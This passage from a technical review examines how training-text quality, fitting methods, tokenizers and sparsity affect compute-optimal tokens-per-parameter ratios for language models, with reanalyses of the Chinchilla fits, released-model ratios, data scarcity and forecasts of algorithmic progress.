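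The fitted loss floor reflects the same weakness. Based on the constant ρ_n, rewrites have only about a fortieth of the density of natural text in the part of the test text that natural pages cover better, so the floor rises again as the last natural pages leave the mixture. Kang and colleagues likewise found a slightly narrower range of words in synthetic text than in Common Crawl. But Common Crawl did not give the lowest loss, even though it had the widest range of words and the word frequencies closest to the test text. A moderate share of rewrites seems to help more by improving the average page than it hurts by reducing rare words, provided that enough natural text remains to supply those words.

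## Reanalyses: how far the fitted ratios can be trusted

Much of the variation in published tokens-per-parameter ratios comes from how researchers counted parameters, tuned their runs and fitted their formulas. For example, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules came from different corpora, but the choice of corpus made hardly any difference once researchers corrected Kaplan's 2020 method. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, using a ratio four times too high wastes only about a sixth of the compute.

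### Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules differed

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap between Kaplan's exponent for model size (0.73) and Chinchilla's (0.50) to the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, which make up most of a tiny model and almost none of a large one. For the Chinchilla models, the total count N follows from the count without embeddings, N′, roughly as

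N = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3).

Embeddings therefore make up half the parameters when N′ is about 10 million, but only 1 percent when it is 10 billion.

Pearce and Song put this relation into the Chinchilla loss formula and simulated training for 20 models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues studied, from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion. The best model size, excluding embeddings, grew as C^0.78 with the corrected constants and as C^0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real models with at most 4.6 million parameters. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

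Schaeffer and colleagues altered the Chinchilla parameter counts to see which errors matter. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the level of the best ratio but not its trend. Adding or subtracting a fixed number, up to about 40 million, produced fitted values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.366, the drift exponent then ranges from −0.30 to 0.14, so a counting error can make the best ratio appear to fall or rise with compute. Such an error can't explain a difference between two corpora in a study that counts parameters the same way throughout, but it makes exponents from different studies hard to compare.

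Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 method and then corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. They trained on OpenWebText2, which comes from Reddit and resembles the text Kaplan and colleagues used, and on RefinedWeb, which resembles DeepMind's main web collection. The table gives the exponent a, with the range of best tokens-per-parameter ratios in parentheses.

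| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.864 (5 to 2,617) | 0.835 (8 to 1,536) |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 (8 to 262) | 0.706 (9 to 232) |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.603 (7 to 55) | 0.602 (7 to 50) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 (7 to 42) | 0.571 (10 to 39) |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 (11 to 22) | 0.497 (14 to 16) |

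The starting exponents are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted that figure for batch size. Their unadjusted figure was 0.88.

Leaving out a model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, understates the compute by about 10 percent for the largest models in the study and about 90 percent for the smallest. During warm-up, the opening stretch of training, the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues made warm-up about 1.6 billion tokens long for every model, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the best ratio seemed to fall steeply as compute grew. The batch size of about 524,000 tokens had a similar effect, because at small budgets the best models updated their parameters only a few hundred times.

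Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03. In the final row, the exponent reaches 0.5 without any decay.

The corrections lowered the exponent by about 0.35, while the final exponents for the two corpora differed by only 0.02, with overlapping confidence intervals. The choice of corpus therefore explains little of the variation in the exponent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had reported an exponent of 0.578 for OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the text's high quality. Porian and colleagues obtained 0.518 on the same corpus. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. That explanation would fit the finding by Lovelace and colleagues that scarce text favors larger models.

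The evidence covers only two corpora of ordinary web text, with budgets up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Code or rewritten text might still have a different exponent.

### The error in the Chinchilla fit

The fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected had raised the best ratio of tokens to parameters from about 20 to about 70, with no change to the models or the training text. They reconstructed the data from a chart in which each point's position gives the model size and compute and its color gives the loss. This yielded 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

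The published confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. One of the lead researchers on the Chinchilla study later confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the value being minimized so small that the search met its stopping condition too early. DeepMind had estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data, and those fits also stopped close to where they started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

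When Besiroglu and colleagues let the search finish, they found a standard error of 0.018 for a, so the 80 percent interval is about 50 times as wide as the published one.

### How researchers fit scaling laws

Such errors are hard to catch because many papers leave out the necessary details. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 provided code for the analysis. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Only 13 trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and according to the survey, most did not meaningfully test their law.

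Li and colleagues then refitted the Chinchilla formula to three sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and models of their own with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Several choices changed the recommended split:

- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum above 10^22 FLOP was below 18. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22.
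- Using one learning rate for all their models, instead of the best one for each, changed the result dramatically.
- When they started the search from the published Chinchilla constants, it ended very close to them, even though a wider search found a better fit to the same data.
- Leaving out their largest models caused a major shift.

The choice of error measure mattered less, though it still produced a wide range of recommendations.

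Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why the range of ratios matters so much. Suppose every run uses the same ratio k, so that D = kN, and suppose that α and β are equal. The loss formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The runs can then determine the sum A + B/k^α but not A and B separately, and the best ratio, (B/A)^(1/α), depends on both. If α and β differ slightly, the runs contain very little information about the separate values of A and B.

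A wider range of ratios solves the problem. Kricheli and colleagues derived a test that researchers can apply before training, using only the planned ratios and a rough value of β. With β at 0.28, the test implies that a design with two ratios needs a higher ratio of about 30 if the lower one is 5, and about 270 if the lower one is 20. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed and 13 failed. The Chinchilla runs passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failed designs missed by a fairly small margin, so Kricheli and colleagues consider their fits weak on the split between model size and text but still usable.

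### How the tokenizer changes the ratio

A tokens-per-parameter ratio also depends on how much text a token holds. *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, tests this with 1,308 models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Most of them use an architecture that allows any average token length from 1 to 12 bytes, where a byte is roughly one letter of English.

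For English, the best amount of text was about 60 bytes per parameter, leaving out embeddings, whatever the tokenizer. Longer tokens make each byte cheaper to process, and the best use of the savings is to enlarge the model and the corpus in about equal proportion. At 60 bytes per parameter, the same text gives very different ratios in tokens:

| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Best tokens per parameter |
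|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
| Llama 3 tokenizer with 90 percent of its vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 16 |
| Llama 3 tokenizer | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE, with tokens that can span several words | 6.16 | 10 |

The figure for the Llama 3 tokenizer is close to the 10 to 12 that Apple's researchers found for every method of selecting text. Developers comparing ratios across studies should therefore convert them to bytes first.

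Bytes are also an imperfect unit, because some writing systems need more of them to express the same content. At 10^20 FLOP, the best ratio was 58 bytes per parameter for French and 96 for Russian. The researchers also inserted a meaningless byte between each pair of adjacent bytes in English text, which doubled its length. If nothing else had changed, the best ratio would have doubled from 62 to 124, but they measured 91. Encoding the extra bytes takes some compute, which may explain part of the shortfall. The rest may be measurement error, because the optimum is so flat.

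The value of 60 is less certain than the finding that it stays constant across tokenizers. All runs used the same learning rate and a batch of 2 million bytes, or about 440,000 Llama 3 tokens. That is close to the batch size that Porian and colleagues found too large for small models.

### What a wrong ratio costs

If a developer with a fixed compute budget uses r times the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the model is too small by a factor of √r and the corpus is too large by the same factor. Compared with the best split, the size penalty is multiplied by r^(α/2) and the text penalty is divided by r^(β/2).

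In the earlier example at 10^24 FLOP, the best split was 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion tokens. Its size penalty of 0.07305 and text penalty of 0.06946 together add 0.14251 to the loss floor. For a ratio four times too high, the calculation is:

1. The model has 48 billion parameters and trains on 3.5 trillion tokens.
2. The size penalty rises to 0.07305 × 2^0.3478 = 0.09297.
3. The text penalty falls to 0.06946 / 2^0.3658 = 0.05390.
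4. The total is 0.14687, about 3 percent above the best total.
5. With the best split, the total is proportional to C^(−0.1783). Reaching 0.14687 would therefore take less compute by a factor of (0.14687/0.14251)^(1/0.1783) = 1.18.

The developer has wasted about 16 percent of the budget. For a ratio 182 times too high, the two penalties become 0.1806 and 0.0268. Their sum is 46 percent above the lowest possible sum, and the same calculation gives a factor of 8.2.

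| Ratio relative to the best | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Loss | Compute used, relative to the best split for that loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 1.7 | 18 | 1.960 | 1 |
| 2 | 68 | 2.5 | 36 | 1.961 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 48 | 3.5 | 73 | 1.964 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.5 | 181 | 1.972 | 1.58 |
| 182 | 7.1 | 23 | 3,300 | 2.025 | 8.2 |

The factors in the last column are the same at every budget, because both penalties shrink in the same proportion as compute grows. They are also nearly the same for ratios that are too low.

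The factor of 182 is the largest gap that Ardalani and colleagues calculated between two cleaned versions of the same web text. If it were real, using the ratio for one corpus to train on the other would waste most of the compute budget. The estimate of 8.2 times the compute is rough, since 3,300 tokens per parameter is about ten times the highest ratio in the Chinchilla runs. Most differences found in better-supported studies are between twofold and fourfold, and ignoring them would require 4 to 18 percent more compute.

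### A shift in the ratio and a shift in the loss

Better text can lower the loss at a given compute budget much more than keeping the old ratio raises it. In the earlier example, where each token became twice as useful, keeping the old ratio would waste only about 4 percent of the compute, but a forecaster who overlooked the better text would underestimate the effective compute by a factor of two.

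The ratio and the loss can also change independently. Counting parameters differently changes the ratio but not the loss. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, learning-rate decay barely changed the best split but lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit lasted at larger budgets. A stable ratio therefore doesn't show that the training text has no effect on the loss.

Predicting the loss far beyond the measured range is also harder than the usual fits suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and runs from the Llama 3 project. They fitted each set in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute budget and 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set, the predicted compute needed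 to reach the same loss was 14 to 146 times as high under the most pessimistic fit as under the most optimistic one.

Part of this range arises because the standard search missed the best fit, leaving a fitting error between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. But a better search would not always help. In an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the minimum error still differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. One likely reason is that a lower loss floor can offset a smaller exponent within the measured range.

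### What a convincing fit needs

Researchers have to tune the learning rate and batch size for each model size, or the smallest models will distort the trend. Porian and colleagues used 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP for tuning, somewhat more than for a single scaling experiment, but later concluded that tests on models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, with about a fourteenth of the compute. They also found that the lowest loss at each budget followed a smooth curve only when the runs were well tuned, so an irregular curve can indicate poor tuning.

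A fit also needs to be tested beyond the range of the runs used to make it. Porian and colleagues trained one model with about three times their largest budget, and its loss matched their prediction. This supports their loss prediction, but a single run can't show that the model's ratio was the best one. Testing the ratio requires training models of several sizes at the larger budget, as Luo and colleagues did for code.

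The confidence interval should be for the ratio at the intended compute budget, because a narrow interval for the exponent a can be misleading. The ratio scales with compute as C^(1−2a), so an error of 0.025 in a changes it 1.8-fold over a 100,000-fold extrapolation. The interval also covers only random variation between runs, so resampling the runs can't detect a systematic error, such as a batch size that was too large for all the small models.

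Finally, researchers should calculate the ratio on more than one validation set. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, the choice of validation set alone changed the best ratio by up to sixfold. Researchers who use only one could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the training text.

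## What released models show about text and model size

Many developers now train their models on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule prescribes, mainly because small and sparse models cost less to run. The ratios they choose are therefore poor evidence about the compute-optimal split between model size and text, or about how better text changes that split.

### Ratios in released models

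The next table starts with Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 405B. The figures for the newer models come from their developers' technical reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *Olmo 3* by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

Several of these models are mixtures of experts, which split many of their layers into separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for each token are called active parameters. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total, so the active count replaces N in 6ND.

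| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Repetition and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 | 70 | 1.4 | 20 | 20 | 1.2 passes over main web data, 3.4 over Wikipedia |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 39 | 39 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 16 | – |
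| Olmo 3 32B | 32 | 32 | 5.5 | 170 | 170 | Best web pages up to 7 times; about 1% synthetic |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 670 | 21 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | 45 | 2,800 | 82 | – |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 21.9 | 5,800 | 5,800 | About 45% synthetic |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 | 32 | 21.9 | 680 | 680 | About 45% synthetic |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 36 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 4,700 | 610 | About 45% synthetic |
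| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 376 | 24 | 15.1 | 640 | 40 | Similar mix |

A dash marks a model without a comparable figure. The K2-Horizon parameter counts exclude embeddings, and the token counts for Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon exclude shorter later stages of training. The models also use different tokenizers, which affects their token counts. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train that model would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

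The number of training tokens per active parameter often follows from the size of the model. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi built one corpus for K2-Horizon and trained four models of different sizes on all of it, so the ratio varies more than eightfold among them.

### Why developers overtrain small models

The Chinchilla rule minimizes training compute, but a model also needs compute every time someone uses it. Sardana and colleagues, quoted in Thompson (2023), say developers who expect about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends.

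Reading or writing one token takes about 2N operations. If users run T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT.

A smaller model lowers the second term but raises the first, because it needs more text to reach the same loss. The table below uses the corrected Chinchilla constants to show the size of this tradeoff for three models that all reach a loss of 1.960, the lowest possible with 10^24 FLOP of training. The last column gives the number of tokens the smaller model must process in deployment before its savings offset its extra training compute.

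| Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Break-even against the largest model (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.7 | 18 | 1.0 × 10^24 | – |
| 48 | 4.4 | 91 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 31 | 1,300 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 24 |

Halving the model's size means using 26 percent more compute to train it, but half as much for every token it later generates. A popular service would soon make up for the extra training compute. Thompson estimated that ChatGPT was writing 45 billion words a day in December 2022, and at that rate it would produce 2.7 trillion tokens in about six weeks. Halving the model again would require a much larger increase in training compute, and a model with fewer than about 14 billion parameters could not match the original model no matter how much text it was trained on.

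Memory limits can push the ratio even higher, because a model that runs on a phone has to be small however much it costs to train. The highest ratios Thompson lists are 80,000 tokens per parameter for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-350M and 60,000 for Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Meta chose 1,875 tokens per parameter for one Llama 3 model and 39 for a larger one, so the 1,875 figure is not a general "scaling law", although Thompson's page lists it as one.

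At ratios like these, even big differences in the amount of text change the loss little. Ettinger and colleagues report that their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, raising the training text of a 32-billion-parameter model from 5.5 trillion to 36 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.02, so the two models might have performed similarly even if their training text had been equally good.

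### How sparsity and distillation move the ratio

Whether a mixture-of-experts model looks overtrained depends on which parameters one counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks heavily overtrained at 670 tokens per active parameter, but almost exactly Chinchilla-optimal at 21 tokens per total parameter. Neither comparison is sound, because DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla rule to dense models.

The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters is different for sparse models. Thompson reproduces a table from a 2024 University of Warsaw study of models with 64 times as many total as active parameters. Their optimal ratio falls from 44 tokens per active parameter at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 8 at 5 × 10^25. Current designs differ from the models in that study, including in how sparse they are. *Kimi K3*, for instance, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or one in 27. If the result still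 holds for current designs, the large open-weight models were trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal.

Counting total rather than active parameters can even reverse the trend in tokens per parameter. DeepSeek concluded in 2024 that the better the text, the more of any additional compute should go into model size. Its dense 67-billion-parameter model from that year was trained on about 30 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a lower ratio by total parameters, which could support that conclusion, and a much higher one by active parameters, which could count against it.

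In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one, either by imitating its predictions or by training on text it wrote. The small model benefits from the larger model's compute, which 6ND leaves out. K2-Horizon's corpus includes 800 billion tokens of mathematical solutions written by a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. At 2N operations per token, generating them took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. That figure excludes the compute used to train the Qwen model. The small model's ratio of training tokens to parameters therefore doesn't account for all the compute that contributed to it.

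### Two DeepSeek models and the role of text quality

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shows how hard it is to tell how much of a gain comes from better text. Its developers say it performs "fully on par" with its predecessors, including the much larger V4-Pro, and attribute the results partly to substantial improvements in how they select training text.

The model uses 8 billion active parameters to process a prompt and 16 billion to generate text. Training requires a prediction at every position, so the 6ND estimate of training compute uses the larger number and comes to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same estimate for V4-Pro is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the two models performed equally well, all the changes together would have a compute multiplier of a little over 2.

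V4.1-Flash scored lower than V4-Pro on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Most of the gaps are small, but on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, V4.1-Flash answered 42.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 55.2 percent for V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash predicted DeepSeek's internal documents and code better than V4-Pro did. The new corpus contains more recent code, which may have helped.

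Even a clear win would not isolate the text, because DeepSeek changed so much else:

- The new model has a different architecture, including a lookup memory with another 196 billion parameters.
- DeepSeek modified the optimizer.
- Training covered 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion.
- About an eighth of those tokens came from data that combines images and text.

Architecture alone can have a large effect on compute. K2-Horizon's 32B model and its sparse 36B-A4B model trained on the same text with almost the same settings. The sparse model used about a seventh of the compute per token, and late in pretraining it was only 1.2 to 3.7 points behind on four benchmarks. To measure the effect of its new corpus, DeepSeek would have to train one architecture on both the old and new corpora for the same number of tokens.

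### How much human text is left

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, four times the compute requires twice the text, so demand for text would double every year while the supply stayed almost fixed.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the value of repetition. They expected developers to be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier with heavy overtraining.

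The largest corpus in the table, the 45 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fits that forecast. About 39 trillion of those tokens are text only. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 300 trillion in about three years. The calculation is rough because some of the 39 trillion are repeats and a developer could put more of its compute into parameters.

Good text is scarcer than the total suggests. K2-Horizon's developers rated 6.75 trillion tokens of cleaned web text with three classifiers and kept each document's highest rating. Even under this generous rule, only 0.98 trillion tokens reached the top tier and 0.92 trillion the second. Used once, the two tiers would supply less than a tenth of the 21.9 trillion training tokens.

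New sources of text help somewhat. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI collected 238 million PDF documents, mainly from academic sites, and kept 108 million after removing duplicates, private information and low-quality text. Combined with web pages, code and mathematics, these documents made a pool of about 9 trillion tokens.

### Repeating good text and generating more

Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages on each topic by quality and repeated the best ones most often, up to seven times, whereas a conventional filter keeps one copy of every page above a threshold. In their published example, they drop the worst 40 percent of pages and include the top 5 percent seven times. When they drew 250 billion tokens from a pool of 1 trillion, repeating the top 5 percent and filling the rest with single copies of other pages worked better than using one copy of the best quarter.

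A limit of seven passes is also cautious, because at 170 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula gives about nine passes before the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one.

Developers differ more in how they use synthetic text. In Olmo 3, it is concentrated in a short stage after pretraining. According to the published breakdown, synthetic sources make up 58 percent of that stage's 100 billion tokens, but only about 1 percent of all the text the model was trained on.

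K2-Horizon's main corpus contains about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, including mathematical solutions, programming tasks and rewritten web text. Its developers removed unfinished texts and endless loops but did not check most of the answers. They argue that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound reasoning, and that strict checking would make the text less varied. No run has tested this argument by comparing checked with unchecked text at this scale.

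DeepSeek reports removing text written by other models. For V4, it filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. For V4.1-Flash, it also removed the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, reasoning that such text mostly restates existing information and may do harm in long training runs. This is compatible with K2-Horizon's use of model-written text, because its developers chose strong models and deliberately varied their instructions, whereas a web crawl collects whatever people have published.

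The best mixture may also change with scale, as the controlled experiments on rewriting and filtering suggested. K2-Horizon's developers compared three mixtures. At 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture richest in instruction-style examples averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, while the one richest in web text averaged 36.6. Scaling laws fitted to smaller runs predicted that the web-heavy mixture would lead at 31 billion parameters, with 57.4 against 55.1. The developers followed this prediction and used mostly the web-heavy mixture, so they never tested the reversal at full size. The prediction also extrapolated to about 340 times as many tokens as the longest run used to fit the scaling laws.

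### What developers do not disclose

Outsiders can't calculate these ratios for the leading closed models because the parameter and token counts aren't public. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark as models whose developers release neither weights nor architecture and keep their training data opaque. Without the training data, outsiders also can't tell whether a model performs better because of its text or its architecture.

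Most developers who publish open weights disclose their training corpora partly or not at all, according to the same report. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, gives exact model sizes and token totals but describes its corpus in broad categories, such as mathematics, code and long documents, without giving their shares. Olmo 3, K2-Horizon and Instella-MoE are exceptions, with published data mixtures that let other researchers train a different model on the same text.

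## Forecasting capabilities from compute when text changes

Forecasters usually predict a future model's loss from its training compute, its benchmark scores from the loss, and its usefulness for real work from the scores. Better training text can change all three relationships, but it is hard to say by how much because most estimates of past progress combine the effects of better text and better algorithms.

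The supply of text also becomes a problem as compute budgets grow. With 30 trillion filtered tokens, a compute-optimal run of 10^28 FLOP would need four to six passes over the text, which may be tolerable, but a run of 10^29 FLOP would need 14 to 19 passes.

### From compute to loss

Forecasters often express better training text and algorithms as extra compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. If today's text and algorithms are three times as compute-efficient as those of an earlier year, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecaster then reads the loss for that larger budget off the earlier year's scaling curve.

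A single multiplier works only if it is the same at every compute budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore use a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) compute to match the old method at C. As derived earlier, f is constant if every token becomes more useful by the same factor, and it varies if the exponents change. It varies even more if better text lowers the loss floor.

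*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines when selecting text can improve a model's final performance ("advancement") and when it only helps the model get there sooner ("acceleration"). The paper shows that advancement requires a mismatch between the training text and the target that selection can reduce. In one experiment, seven sources had equal weight in both training and testing, so there was almost no mismatch. Average perplexity was 19.71 with equal shares of each source, and between 19.66 and 20.17 with five methods meant to find better shares.

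Forecasters usually care about targets that differ from the average web page, such as exam questions or programming, so data selection could lower the floor for those targets. The next table compares two hypothetical improvements, using the corrected Chinchilla constants. One doubles the value of every token, which gives a compute multiplier of 2 at every budget, and the other lowers the floor by 0.02.

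| Compute (FLOP) | Loss reduction if tokens are worth twice as much | Compute multiplier if the floor is 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.017 | 2.3 |
| 10^26 | 0.007 | 8.6 |
| 10^28 | 0.003 | 1,400 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the two improvements would look almost the same. At 10^28 FLOP, further training on the old text would reduce loss so slowly that matching the effect of a slightly lower loss floor would take an enormous amount of extra compute. A compute multiplier measured at one budget can therefore be badly wrong at another.

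### From loss to benchmark scores

Two models with the same loss on web text can differ in how well they answer questions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They measured each model's loss on general text, L_x, and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, L_y, which they used in place of accuracy. The two losses followed

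L_y = K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where E_x and E_y are the loss floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text shifted this curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer made only a small difference, and changing the model size or optimizer settings made almost none.

The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Mamba's architecture is quite different from Llama's.

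| Architecture | Training text | General text | Five benchmarks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

A forecaster who looked only at the loss on general text would have expected the two Llama models to do equally well on the benchmarks. Most of the gap between them comes from MMLU. The averages on the other four benchmarks are 4.49 for FineWeb-Edu and 4.64 for C4, and the C4 model was slightly better on HellaSwag. The size of the forecast error therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

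*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found no such shift between fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. All its runs fell on a single curve when benchmark results were plotted against loss on held-out Dolma-3 text, both for average accuracy on five benchmarks and for loss on answers to mathematics, trivia and programming questions.

The two findings are compatible, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared different corpora, while every run in *Bridging* started from the same one. Repetition adds no new kind of text, so it is unlikely to shift the curve. The result for paraphrases is more surprising and may not hold in general. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, text from the same rewriter greatly lowered the loss on mathematics but not on C4. A forecaster can probably keep an old curve when a developer only repeats text, but should fit a new one when the sources,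 the filter or the share of rewritten text changes.

### From scores to real work

Training on text that resembles a benchmark can raise the benchmark score without helping much on other tasks. In Apple's experiments, the text selection that did best on its ten target benchmarks did no better than unfiltered text on 39 others. Ho also thinks tuning models for benchmarks inflates estimates of progress, but only somewhat, because models generalize to some extent.

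The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which can hide differences between tasks. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 points to 164.

Epoch AI also found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged code that required very high effort on about 2 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8 percent a year later. AI assistance is a plausible cause of the increase, but the data cover only one project and can't isolate the effect of better training text.

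### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress compare released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first measures how fast scores rise with compute within one family of models, such as Llama, whose members share nearly the same text and methods. Suppose the score rises by k whenever compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and that new methods raise the score by Δb a year at constant compute. The annual efficiency gain is then

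e^(Δb/k).

For the first Llama family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives a gain of about 5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2-fold to 10-fold. Better text raises Δb. It could also change k, which would make the gain depend on the compute budget, but the paper had too little data to test this.

Ho lists several estimates, including those from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). All mostly cover pretraining.

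| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |

Ho's own best guess is a 10-fold gain a year, including later stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The intervals are wide partly because developers rarely disclose training compute, so there are few models to compare. Extrapolating from a single pair can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the yearly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

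Distillation also complicates forecasting, because the estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. But a developer can't use distillation to surpass the best existing model in the same way, because it needs a strong teacher first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore excludes distilled models.

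Estimates of how fast others can catch up with an existing model may be higher for the same reason. The highest estimate is from the forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, though a commenter on the post thinks it is too high.

### The share that comes from text

Epoch AI's 2024 study attributed 60 to 95 percent of past gains to more compute and training data, and the rest to new algorithms. But it measured training data by quantity, so gains from better text would have counted as algorithmic progress.

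Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that better data has had a far greater effect than most changes to algorithms. Ho finds this plausible, citing the billions that developers spend on data, but notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

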